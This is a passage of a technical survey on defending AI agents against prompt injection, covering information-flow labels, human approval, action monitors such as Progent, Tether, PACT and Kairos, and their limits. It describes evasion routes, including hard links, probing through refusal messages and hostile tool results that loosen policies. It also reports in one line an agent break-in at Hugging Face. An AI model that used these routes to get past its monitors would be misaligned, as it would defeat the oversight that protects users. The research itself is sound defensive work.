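APPA separates exceptions that apply to one call from exceptions that apply to data. A ruling permits a single call and leaves all labels unchanged. A sanitizer is trusted code that produces a cleaned copy of some data, for example by removing personal details, and gives the copy a less restrictive label.

Suppose Alex's context label is {Alex}, and the agent tries to send Priya a message. The monitor composes the exact call, including the recipient and the full text, and submits it to an authority, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. If the authority approves, the monitor uses up the ruling and sends the message in a single step. The agent can't reuse the approval to message Marco, send different text or send the same message again. If a call needs several people's consent, the monitor collects a ruling from each.

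Every authority has a mandate, set in advance, that limits which requirements it may waive and for which recipients. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even an attacker who controls everything the model reads can't make a call with an unmet requirement go through unless some authority's mandate covers that requirement. Broad mandates weaken this guarantee. For example, if a fixed rule may approve any message to company staff, an attacker can have the agent send Alex's private mail to any employee. A model that serves as the authority may also misjudge a call, though it can't exceed its mandate.

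With a sanitizer, the agent could instead remove the sales figures from its draft and receive a copy labeled {Alex, Priya, Marco}. It could then use the copy in any number of messages without further approval. This saves effort, but every later message may repeat a detail that the sanitizer missed. Sanitizers work best on data with a recognizable form, such as card numbers, so they have the same limits as GitHub's scan for credentials.

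A ruling therefore suits a rare or sensitive release, and a sanitizer suits a frequent one that software can clean reliably. Neither is a good fit for the manager's summary, because it has no fixed form that software could check, and if the user wants one every week, someone has to approve each one.

### Human approval

In most of these designs, a person decides the difficult cases. Microsoft warns that this scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts become desensitized and approve them without much thought. The users who told Claude Desktop to always allow GitHub calls had removed the prompts for those calls altogether.

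Labels can improve the prompts as well as reduce their number. When a prompt shows only a tool and its arguments, the user has to guess why the call matters. A monitor with access to the labels can also show where untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to what. In the Teams policy, the warning lists the additional readers only by user ID, so the client would have to translate the IDs into names before Alex could notice that one of the readers is Marco.

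An attacker can't forge the labels in such a prompt but may have written the rest of it. Under the Teams policy, the system asks the user only when the context is untrusted, so the attacker may have written the proposed message, perhaps with a plausible reason for urgency. Kolluri and colleagues note that prompts therefore need careful design, which they leave to future work.

The user may also lack the authority to approve. Being allowed to read Priya's preview of the sales figures doesn't entitle Alex to release them. Sabelfeld and Sands describe an older scheme, the decentralized label model of Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, in which a label records the data's owners and only the owner who set a restriction may relax it. The reader sets in FIDES and the Teams policy don't record an owner, so the request for approval goes to whoever is running the agent. APPA can route the request to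 someone else if the operator has set up an authority for it.

Human approval is the least tested part of these systems. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their experiments that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, so their results can show how often an agent has to ask for approval but not how often people decide correctly.

### A planner that knows the policy

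An agent that doesn't know the policy often asks for approval that it could have avoided. Alex's agent, for example, lost three calls by fetching the restaurant's directions too early. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that tries to plan around such problems. It uses FIDES for the enforcement and changes what the main model knows:

- **Policies:** each tool's description states whether a call has consequences, sends data out or is always allowed.
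- **Labels:** the model can see the current label of its own context.
- **Planning:** before it opens a hidden variable, the model is meant to call a planning tool, where it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterward.
- **Endorsement:** when it opens a variable, the model can ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted.

With this information, Alex's agent could leave the web page in a variable or fetch it last, and no call would need approval.

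Endorsement helps when an agent has to act on what it reads. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. Without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email before the agent opens it, the agent can make all ten calls after that one approval.

Suppose that k later calls would need approval in an untrusted context. Endorsing the email requires one question, and opening it without endorsement requires k, so endorsement saves questions when k is greater than 1 and wastes one when k is 0. The model has to estimate k before it reads the email. If it opens the email without endorsement, Prudentia opens all the hidden variables at once, because the context is now untrusted and hiding the others would no longer save any questions.

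The model decides whether to request endorsement while its context is still trusted, so planted text can't influence that decision. This comes close to what Sabelfeld and Sands call robust endorsement, where untrusted data must not affect the decision to endorse. But the user still has to judge the untrusted text.

A single endorsement also permits far more than a single approval. If the attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the email, the agent will treat it as trusted like the other ten, and the monitor will allow any call that requires a trusted context. Someone approving calls one at a time would at least see the eleventh call. An endorsement could be limited to a stated purpose, such as creating calendar events from this email but not making payments. Prudentia's two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, can't express that limit.

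Kolluri and colleagues left out the matching option for confidentiality, which would let the user declassify a document once for all later calls. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should judge each call. The same argument partly applies to endorsement, since an email that is a reasonable basis for a calendar entry may be a poor basis for a payment.

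Prudentia's planning adds no new way to bypass the policy, because the monitor still checks every call. If the model plans badly, the user gets an unnecessary question or the task fails. In tests, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, but that measure counts endorsing a long email the same as approving one short message. An agent that asks less often reduces fatigue only if the user can answer its remaining questions.

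## Checking actions without tracking data

A monitor that checks only the proposed call does not track labels, so it needs no declassification or endorsement. Its decisions depend on its policy, which can be as simple as a list of permitted tools or as complex as a set of rules about everything the agent has done so far.

### From tool lists to conditions on arguments

One of AgentDojo's standard defenses has a model pick the tools a request requires, then removes the others before the agent starts. This works well for tasks that only involve reading. But the email task needs the mail tool, and a list of tools can't allow mail to the boss while forbidding mail to a stranger.

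*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) adds conditions on arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions, such as equaling a value, belonging to a list or matching a text pattern. For each call, Progent checks the tool's forbid rules first, then its allow rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to continue the task some other way, but it can instead end the run or ask the user to decide.

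A policy in this style for the email task could be:

```
allow fetch_page when url == page_named_by_user
allow send_email when to == "boss" and cc == []
```

| Proposed call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fetch the page | allowed |
| Email the summary to the boss | allowed |
| Email the summary to the attacker | refused |
| Email the summary to the boss with a copy to the attacker | refused |
| Email a falsified summary to the boss | allowed |

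The policy allows the honest email and blocks the hijacked one, whereas the basic FIDES loop blocked both. But without the condition on `cc`, the attacker could receive a copy. The policy also doesn't restrict the email's body.

Nobody wants to write such a policy for every request, so Progent has a model draft it from the user's words before the agent reads anything else. After later tool results, the model may propose changes. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is software that decides logical formulas, tests whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

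A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change that allows no new calls takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model that drafts the policy proposes adding the tools for reading mail, looking up the account and posting. This expands the policy and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the account, the model restricts posts to that account, which needs no approval. The agent then reads an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the model, adding permission to send email would expand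 the policy again, and the approver could refuse.

The solver can detect that an update adds permissions, but not whether the task needs them. Alice's list and the hostile email both lead to requests for new permissions, and the approver has to tell them apart. A restriction can also do harm. If the agent is allowed to post to anyone, a hostile tool result could lead the model to restrict posts to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this change because it adds no permissions, and the agent could then post to the attacker but not to the user.

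On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. In that test, the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy, so the result reflects how well the model drafted policies more than what the solver can guarantee. With policies drafted from the request and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and only 6% of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because hostile tool results may lead the model to loosen the policy. The solver addresses this problem only if the software does not approve expansions automatically.

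### Compiling written policies

Some rules stay the same from one request to the next, such as an airline's ban on changing basic-economy bookings. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies containing such rules into a gate that checks tool calls. A model extracts candidate rules from the document, and ordinary software checks them against the tool descriptions. The finished gate runs without a model and relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own claims.

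Many of the extracted rules would not have worked. The model turned a requirement to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. It also required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so an agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. Other rules referred to arguments that the tools don't have. The software repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail candidates for structural defects like these.

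A well-formed rule can still block ordinary work. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replay recorded runs of an undefended agent through the gate. In their development domain, this exposed a rule that blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs.

On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with no attacker, an undefended agent violated the airline's policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something, compared with 2.6% with the gate. For the retailer, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. With the gate, task success held steady or improved in both domains, so an agent can break many written rules without any benefit to the customer.

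### Rules about earlier events

Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a rule might require approval before a payment or allow a report to be sent only once. To enforce such rules, the monitor needs a record of past events.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with links from each event to the events that may have influenced it. Before each action, it evaluates rules such as:

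```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule denies action `a` if it is a protected call and has no recorded approval. A denial overrides any permission. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so one rule can follow a chain of events of any length. FORGE can use such a rule to block an email that depends on both untrusted and secret input, with the record of events serving as a record of provenance.

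Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a missing record can make a rule too strict or too lenient. If the record of an approval is missing, the rule above blocks a legitimate call. If nobody recorded that a document was untrusted, a rule against untrusted input allows a call it should block. Palumbo and colleagues therefore assume that the facts are accurate. They also assume that the monitor intercepts every action and that the policy expresses what the user intended.

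*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds limited-use permissions. In the main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. The policy requires the body to come from a tool that selects the public fields and the address to come from a designated directory. The monitor uses up the permission before it runs the mail tool, so a failed attempt also uses it up. This prevents a retry from delivering the fields twice, but Alice may not receive them at all.

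Limited permissions are also hard to revise safely. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

Suppose a policy has two single-use permissions, the first for deleting file B and the second for deleting file A, and each deletion uses up the first permission that covers it. An agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B, so this legitimate task now fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

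Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean which kinds of revision preserve every sequence of calls that worked before. They wrote 51 test revisions, and their checks certified all 21 that preserved the earlier sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report's send limit to two preserves the earlier sequences but lets the report go out twice.

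### The argument for checking actions

The case for this approach assumes that an agent causes harm through its actions, that software can intercept all of these actions before they take effect, and that it can judge an action without understanding how the model chose it. If so, the software can block a prohibited action whether it came from planted text, a mistake or the model's own aims. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also holds that prohibited actions should be blocked regardless of their cause.

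The last premise has good experimental support. Progent's tests involved planted instructions, while the violations on τ²-bench were the agent's own errors. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on recorded runs in which coding agents pursued a harmful side task alongside their assigned work. The monitor blocked every attack that it could model. An integrity label would not help much with errors or harmful aims, since a model can make a bad tool call without having read anything untrusted.

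Action policies are also easy to tighten. If a company removes a permission and changes nothing else, everything the old policy prohibited remains prohibited. (Agenra's ordered permissions are an exception, since removing one can change which of the others a call uses.)

All of this depends on a policy that separates harmful calls from useful ones. For some security goals, no monitor can enforce such a policy exactly.

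### What a monitor can learn from one run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy. Such a monitor has no access to the program's future or to what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only under three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run separately. If S is the set of possible runs, the policy has the form "p(σ) for every σ in S", where p is a test of one run.
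2. A run that has already failed the test can't be repaired by what happens next, because the program might stop at any point.
3. Every run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad event never happens. Access control is a safety property, but a guarantee that the agent will eventually finish its task isn't, because an unfinished run could always finish later. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines the result by separating actions that the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's monitor can block an outgoing email, for instance, but can't stop a stranger from writing one.

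Noninterference fails the first condition. When the program in the earlier example posts "Hello" because a salary is above 100,000, the monitor observes only a harmless word. Whether that word reveals anything depends on what the program would have posted for a lower salary, which only a different run would show. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give that name to policies that apply to a whole set of runs, and every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty.

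This limit also applies to monitors that track labels, since they watch only one run. Schneider notes that a monitor can still prevent a flow by enforcing a stricter safety property that rules it out. He gives the example of a two-state monitor that allows sending until the program reads a file, then refuses every attempt to send. A context label works the same way but has more states. The needless refusals in label creep therefore result from replacing a comparison between runs with a rule about one run.

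Tether uses the history of files to make this rule less strict. In Sistla and colleagues' main example, an agent takes three steps:

1. It uploads a status report to an outside site.
2. It copies a confidential inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again with exactly the same command.

A fixed rule that checks only the command has to treat both uploads alike. Schneider's two-state monitor would refuse both, because uploading a file involves reading it. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. It labels each file, gives the same label to any copy the agent makes, and requires a public label for uploads. The rule still works if the agent copies the inventory through a series of temporary files.

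Here, a record of actions can replace flow tracking inside the model because the data moves directly from file to file. But if the agent reads the inventory into its conversation, Tether falls back on a context label, and label creep returns.

### From commands to effects

A user might want to forbid sending confidential data to strangers, but the monitor receives only a tool call or a shell command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a semantic gap. For example, Claude Code's list of safe commands allowed ping by name and did not account for its side effect. A shell makes the problem much harder because the agent can write and run a new program, and a script's name reveals little about what it will do.

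Tether observes a command's effects instead of interpreting the command. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then translates these records into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action the command took, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both. A single rule about uploads can therefore cover both a standard command and a script the agent has just written.

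These records show that a program read one file and wrote to another, but not whether any content moved between them, so Tether assumes it did. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, Tether counts this as reading every secret file on the disk and blocks later actions.

On two benchmarks of coding and system administration, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and raised false alarms in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Of these false alarms, 17 came from reading secret or sensitive files, as in the disk search, and 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files, which some companies would want to block anyway. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms in 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy in its instructions, auto mode caught 89.2% and raised false alarms in 3.5%.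 It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

The perfect detection rate covers only runs that Tether can fully model. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block those. It also excludes attacks that leave no distinctive sign in the system, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgment about content. They also refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

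In a separate test, an agent was told to get past the monitor. Against an early version, 40% of attacks succeeded, using gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. None succeeded against the third version. The Lean proofs covered the policy, but these gaps were in the software that translates system calls into actions, and the proofs' guarantees hold only if that translation is correct.

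### Drafting a policy from a request

Yu and colleagues also ran the version of Progent that drafts its own policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Sixteen attacks succeeded. Nine involved a request to "pay the bill, like last month", three involved a request to pay a bill stored in a named file, and four involved refunds. None of these requests included the recipient's account number, so the policy allowed payments to any account, including the attacker's.

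NOMOS refused every payment to the attacker in these tasks. Its rule, taken from a written policy, allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, so the check depends on where the account number came from. The rule also blocked the legitimate payment for the stored bill, because the correct account number appeared only in the file. In 8 of 288 runs across the banking tests, the agent diverted an attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

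A more capable model could draft better policies, but it can't recover information that the request leaves out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a text and its formal policy should give the same decisions in every situation the agent can reach. No software can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. For example, a ban on sharing sensitive data does not define which data is sensitive.

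People also leave gaps when they write policies by hand. The original Agenra policy for Alice's report required the message body to be public but didn't require it to come from the report, so the agent could send Alice unrelated public text. Shivakumar and colleagues then required the body to come from the tool that selects public fields. The agent could still run that tool on an attacker's document and send the result. Another rule closed this gap by requiring the tool's input to come from the report.

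Even a policy that grants only what the task needs leaves some choices to the agent. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that exploit these choices, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to pick the attacker's product from several valid options. The harm occurs through an action, but the bad purchase looks like a good one. They also exclude attacks on the agent's text, which may cause harm when a user believes a false reply and acts on it. A policy that judges each call separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of permitted calls.

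### What a refusal reveals

Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can give an attacker information. Suppose an attacker plants text instructing an agent to read a protected password file, and the agent gets the answer "permission denied" instead of "file not found". This answer reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker without having read any of the file. An attacker can also have the agent try many files or services to find out which ones exist and are protected.

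Chinaei argues that label tracking misses this leak because a refused call returns no data to label. This is a fair criticism of confidentiality labels, but the integrity policy in the FIDES loop would still block the email. A monitor that checks only actions has no such safeguard if its policy allows the email.

How much a refusal reveals depends on what information the monitor used to decide. If a rule forbids a file path whether or not the file exists, a refusal reveals only the policy. Tether's refusal of the second upload reveals more, because an agent that knows the policy can infer that the report now contains confidential data. Any rule that depends on secret facts can leak them this way.

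An example from Clarkson and Schneider shows why adding a monitor can create a leak. A system randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit makes the system reveal it every time. Removing runs can never violate a safety property, but it can violate noninterference.

Explanations make the leak worse, but Progent and APPA both rely on them to help blocked agents finish their tasks. A designer can limit the leak by basing explanations only on the call and the public parts of the policy, though some explanations will then be less helpful.

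Chinaei's own monitor, ARM, records each refusal as an event and marks the next call as possibly influenced by it. ARM blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's tests, while a simpler provenance check missed them. Three attacks are too few to show how well ARM works in practice or how often it would block harmless calls. If ARM marks only the next call, an attacker might evade it by having the agent make an unrelated call before sending the email.

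### Actions that bypass the monitor

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and compares eight designs for placing a control. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers can inspect the full content of each request passing through it. It misses programs that the agent starts on its own machine and, unless something else blocks them, direct network connections. A check inside the software that runs the agent covers the calls that software dispatches, but not a background process that keeps running after its call has returned.

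Five of the paths escape every design that works outside the operating system's kernel:

- file and network operations that the agent's software performs directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

A control in the kernel can cover nearly all the paths but has little information about what each action means. For example, the honest and hijacked emails may both go to the same mail server over an encrypted connection, and they would look the same in a kernel record without the message's content. A deployment that needs both coverage and detail has to combine a check on tool arguments with one in the operating system. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 paths in running systems and worked out the rest by analysis, so products may have different gaps.

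The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a failure of complete mediation of this kind.

A check can also come too early. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws approval. The call was authorized when the agent made it, but the message may no longer be authorized when it goes out. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the message again just before delivery, which requires control over the queue as well as the agent.

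## Checking the origin of each argument

NOMOS blocked the attacker's payments with a rule about where one argument, the account number, may come from. Other recent systems apply such rules to every argument. They record provenance, as a labeling defense does, and check it against a policy with different requirements for different arguments.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule that trusted sources, meaning the user and whoever deployed the agent, must authorize the operation and its target. The other arguments may come from anywhere. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice may supply the amount but may not redirect the payment to account C. An attacker who writes the invoice can still inflate the amount. PROVISO trains a neural network to predict which of two actions will turn out safe and useful instead of enforcing the rule directly,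 so it can't guarantee that any particular call obeys the rule.

### Contracts for arguments

PACT, the monitor that Fan and colleagues built, enforces such a rule with fixed checks. Every tool has a contract that gives each argument one of six roles, and the role determines how much trust a value needs:

| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, file path, account | user |
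| Command | shell command, query that changes data | trusted or user, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access key | trusted |
| Content | message body, summary, report | external |
| Selector | identifier, filter | depends on the tool |
| Control | overwrite flag, test mode | a cautious default |

The trust levels, from highest to lowest, are "trusted" (constants from the agent's own software), "user" (what the user typed), "tool output" (structured results from internal tools) and "external" (web pages, emails, files and anything else an attacker may have written).

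For each value v, PACT records the set of sources that contributed to it, O(v), and its trust level, τ(v). It also records any open obligations, B(v), which are steps such as a confirmation that must happen before a tool may use the value. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records into

⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

This works like the join of two labels. The result keeps every source and obligation and takes the lower trust level.

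Just before a call runs, PACT tests each argument:

1. Its trust level must be at least the minimum in the contract.
2. Its sources must not include any that the contract forbids for this argument.
3. The agent must have met every obligation that comes with the value or the contract.

If any argument fails, PACT blocks the whole call. In the email task, the tests go like this:

| Argument | Role and minimum trust | Honest run | Hijacked run |
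|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | target, user | from the user: passes | from the page: fails |
| Body | content, external | from the page: passes | from the page: passes |

PACT therefore allows the legitimate email and blocks the hijacked one. The Progent policy for this task did too, but PACT uses the same contract for the email tool on every request.

Suppose the user identifies the recipient only as "my boss", and the agent looks up the address in the company directory. The address then has the trust level "tool output", which is too low for a recipient. A contract can name trusted procedures that issue limited certificates for such cases. Each certificate specifies which failed test it excuses, which procedure issued it, which roles it covers and the highest trust level it can confer. The directory could certify the address for use as a target, but the certificate would not let the agent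 use the same text as a command. The address also keeps a record of its original sources for later checks.

A certificate is therefore an endorsement limited to a stated purpose. The procedure that issues it becomes part of the trusted computing base. If strangers can edit the directory, the procedure may certify an attacker's address.

### One verdict per call

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor with a single label for each call can't separate the two emails. Suppose the monitor sees only the lowest trust level among the call's arguments:

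1. In the honest run, the recipient has the level "user" and the body has the level "external". The lowest is "external".
2. In the hijacked run, both arguments have the level "external", so the lowest is again "external".
3. The monitor sees the same label in both runs and has to give the same verdict.
4. If it blocks the call, it blocks the honest summary. If it allows the call, the summary goes to the attacker.

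PACT avoids this problem because it tests the recipient separately, and the recipient's level differs between the runs.

The theorem applies only to monitors that decide based on this one label, so it does not cover Progent, which checks the address itself.

### The controlled test

Fan and colleagues tested the rule in 17 scenarios involving email, messaging, files, code, programming interfaces and calendars. They supplied the correct provenance, so the test measured the rule and not PACT's ability to trace values. Their percentages work out to nine honest tasks and eight attacks:

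| Monitor | Honest tasks completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Reimplementation of FIDES | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Reimplementation of CaMeL | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| PACT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The setup nearly guarantees PACT's perfect score. In each attack, untrusted content fills an argument that directs the agent's authority, and PACT checks for this with the right answer supplied. PACT also made no errors in 50 further scenarios, 30 attacks written after the contracts were final, or 75 runs of up to 20 steps, but it had the same advantage in these tests.

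The ablations, in which Fan and colleagues removed parts of PACT, are more informative. Without roles, a single threshold applied to all of a tool's arguments, and PACT still stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40% of honest tasks, down from 100%. Without tracking across steps, the agent completed every honest task, but security fell from 100% to 80%.

The attacks that got through in the second case passed a value through an intermediate tool. For example, an agent might summarize a web page and give the summary to a tool that changes a server's configuration. Merging never raises a value's trust level, but a separate specification sets the level of each tool's output. The summary may therefore be labeled "tool output" even though the page was external. A monitor that checks only the latest step accepts the summary. PACT's record still lists the web page as a source, and the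 configuration tool's contract forbids that source.

A comparison on AgentDojo gives weaker support for roles. When every argument needed a level of at least "user", the agent completed 14 of 97 tasks and resisted all 27 attacks. With the threshold lowered to "external", it completed 18 tasks and resisted 25 attacks. With PACT's roles, it also completed 18 tasks and resisted 26 attacks, one more than with the lower threshold.

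### FIDES as published

Fan and colleagues present FIDES as judging whole calls. This fits the basic version in Costa and colleagues' paper, where every argument gets the same label and the policy for consequential actions blocks the honest email. The theorem applies to that version.

But in the full version, each argument can have its own label, and Costa and colleagues propose requiring a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. PACT draws the same distinction. The theorem therefore counts against whole-call checks but not against FIDES as published. The term "whole-call" also fits CaMeL poorly, since its interpreter tracks the labels of individual values.

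The five attacks that the FIDES reimplementation missed are also hard to reconcile with the published design. With correct labels, the policy for consequential actions would have blocked every call in which untrusted content filled an argument. In the theorem's model, each tool is either protected or unprotected. If the reimplementation protected only some of the tools, both needless refusals and missed attacks would be expected. In another test by Fan and colleagues, with 25 scenarios from fields such as healthcare and online shopping, the FIDES reimplementation stopped all 11 attacks but completed only 5 of 14 legitimate tasks. They note that their reimplementations compare ways of enforcing a policy and don't reproduce the full systems.

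FIDES is stricter than PACT in that it also labels the choice of tool. PACT's guarantee does not cover attacks in which planted text gets the agent to run a dangerous tool with trusted values.

### Finding the origin of a value

PACT and the full version of FIDES can apply almost the same rule to an email, but they obtain the separate labels differently. FIDES hides the page from the main model, while PACT lets the model read the page and then has the monitor work out where each argument came from. PACT's proofs assume that this step never misses a source. If that assumption were taken strictly, PACT would need a context label and would block the honest email as well.

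PACT compares values to find an argument's origin. An argument that exactly matches something the user typed gets the level "user", and one that matches a field in an earlier tool result gets that field's record. Further rules handle recognizable transformations. If the origin is still unclear, PACT assumes low trust for roles that carry authority and uses a language model to classify the rest.

A match shows that the user mentioned the address, but not that the user chose it as the recipient. If the request mentions both the boss and an accountant, a planted instruction could make the agent pick the wrong one, and the address would still match.

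PACT also drafts its contracts automatically from the names and descriptions of a tool's arguments. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4%. If both figures count arguments and the errors are independent, PACT would get both right for about two-thirds of arguments. Some arguments are hard to classify because their names have several meanings. For example, a "query" may be harmless text for a search engine or a command that changes a database.

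Many of these errors only cause needless refusals, because PACT defaults to the stricter treatment when a role or origin is uncertain. On AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer both roles and provenance, all five models completed fewer tasks with it than without a defense. The most dangerous error is giving a tool's output too much trust, because no other check in PACT reliably catches it.

When Fan and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the roles to wrong ones, PACT still had 90.5% security. Security fell to 40% when they marked every target as content. Real mistakes may be more like the second case, at least within a single tool, because if PACT mislabels a tool's recipient field as content, it repeats the error on every call to that tool.

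A reviewer can catch such errors in the contracts, and the work may be manageable. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, and PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. The trial was too small to show how well PACT handles unusual tools or determined attackers.

### Values that only untrusted sources can supply

Even perfect knowledge of an argument's origin doesn't always determine whether a call should be allowed. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's path only from search results, which are untrusted. The task fails under a rule that requires the path to come from the user, but a rule that accepts any search result may let an attacker get the agent to send a different file.

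The paper's own system, SARA, distinguishes information that completes an authorized task from information that expands it. A separate model examines each tool result for text that requests an action, and SARA records the requested actions and their arguments. Before a call with real effects, SARA checks whether the user's goal and the results of earlier authorized calls support the call. SARA doesn't accept a value from a planted request just because the value reappears in a later result. These checks depend on judgments about meaning, which can be wrong.

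*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also describes AuthGraph, which lists in advance the tools that may supply each critical argument. Such a list could allow the file path to come from the search tool but not from an email. It doesn't guarantee that the search returned the right file, so someone who can add files to the search index might still plant a decoy.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records provenance for each argument, and it checks the call's effects against permissions derived only from the user's request, so text the model writes can't widen those permissions. The software can recognize protected values in several encoded forms, but it misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. The strongest guarantees cover a strict configuration. All the experiments used a looser one that can restore a blocked call, so the results don't measure how useful the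 strict version would be.

### Matching values from outside the agent

PACT needs access to the agent's tool calls and results, but *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works without access to the agent's internals. The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine, and Kairos controls the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. A script the agent has written must cross the same boundary as an ordinary tool call, so it can't bypass the monitor.

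Kairos can't follow labels through the agent, so it assigns them again at the boundary. It keeps a list of values from trusted sources, which can include the user's request. When the agent tries to change a file or send something out, the values that control the action, such as the destination, recipient or command, must match an entry on the list, ignoring capitalization and spaces. Other values, such as the body of an email, don't need a match. Kairos also keeps a list of sensitive data and searches for it in everything the agent sends.

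If the agent rewrites a value, Kairos doesn't match it to either list. As a result, Kairos delays a legitimate action that uses a rewritten trusted address, and it may let a rewritten secret out. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume, for this part of the defense, that a hijacked agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. Kairos also can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one.

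When a steering value has no match, Kairos can hold the action while the agent continues on a temporary copy of its files. In Hempel and colleagues' example, a planted guide leads a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the installation alone isn't good evidence of an attack. But when the agent commits its work, the hook tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks this, and a reviewer, either a person or another language model, then has the evidence to discard the hook. The reviewer can release actions that the policy left undecided, but not actions that Kairos blocked.

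On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks without an attack. Hempel and colleagues also tried refusing every undecided action instead of sending it to a reviewer. Attack success hardly changed, but task completion fell to 42.7%. Value matching therefore provided most of the security, while the reviewer and the ability to hold actions accounted for about half of the completed tasks.

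The reviewer also reads untrusted text, which can mislead it. On a benchmark where an attacker rewrites failed injections, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

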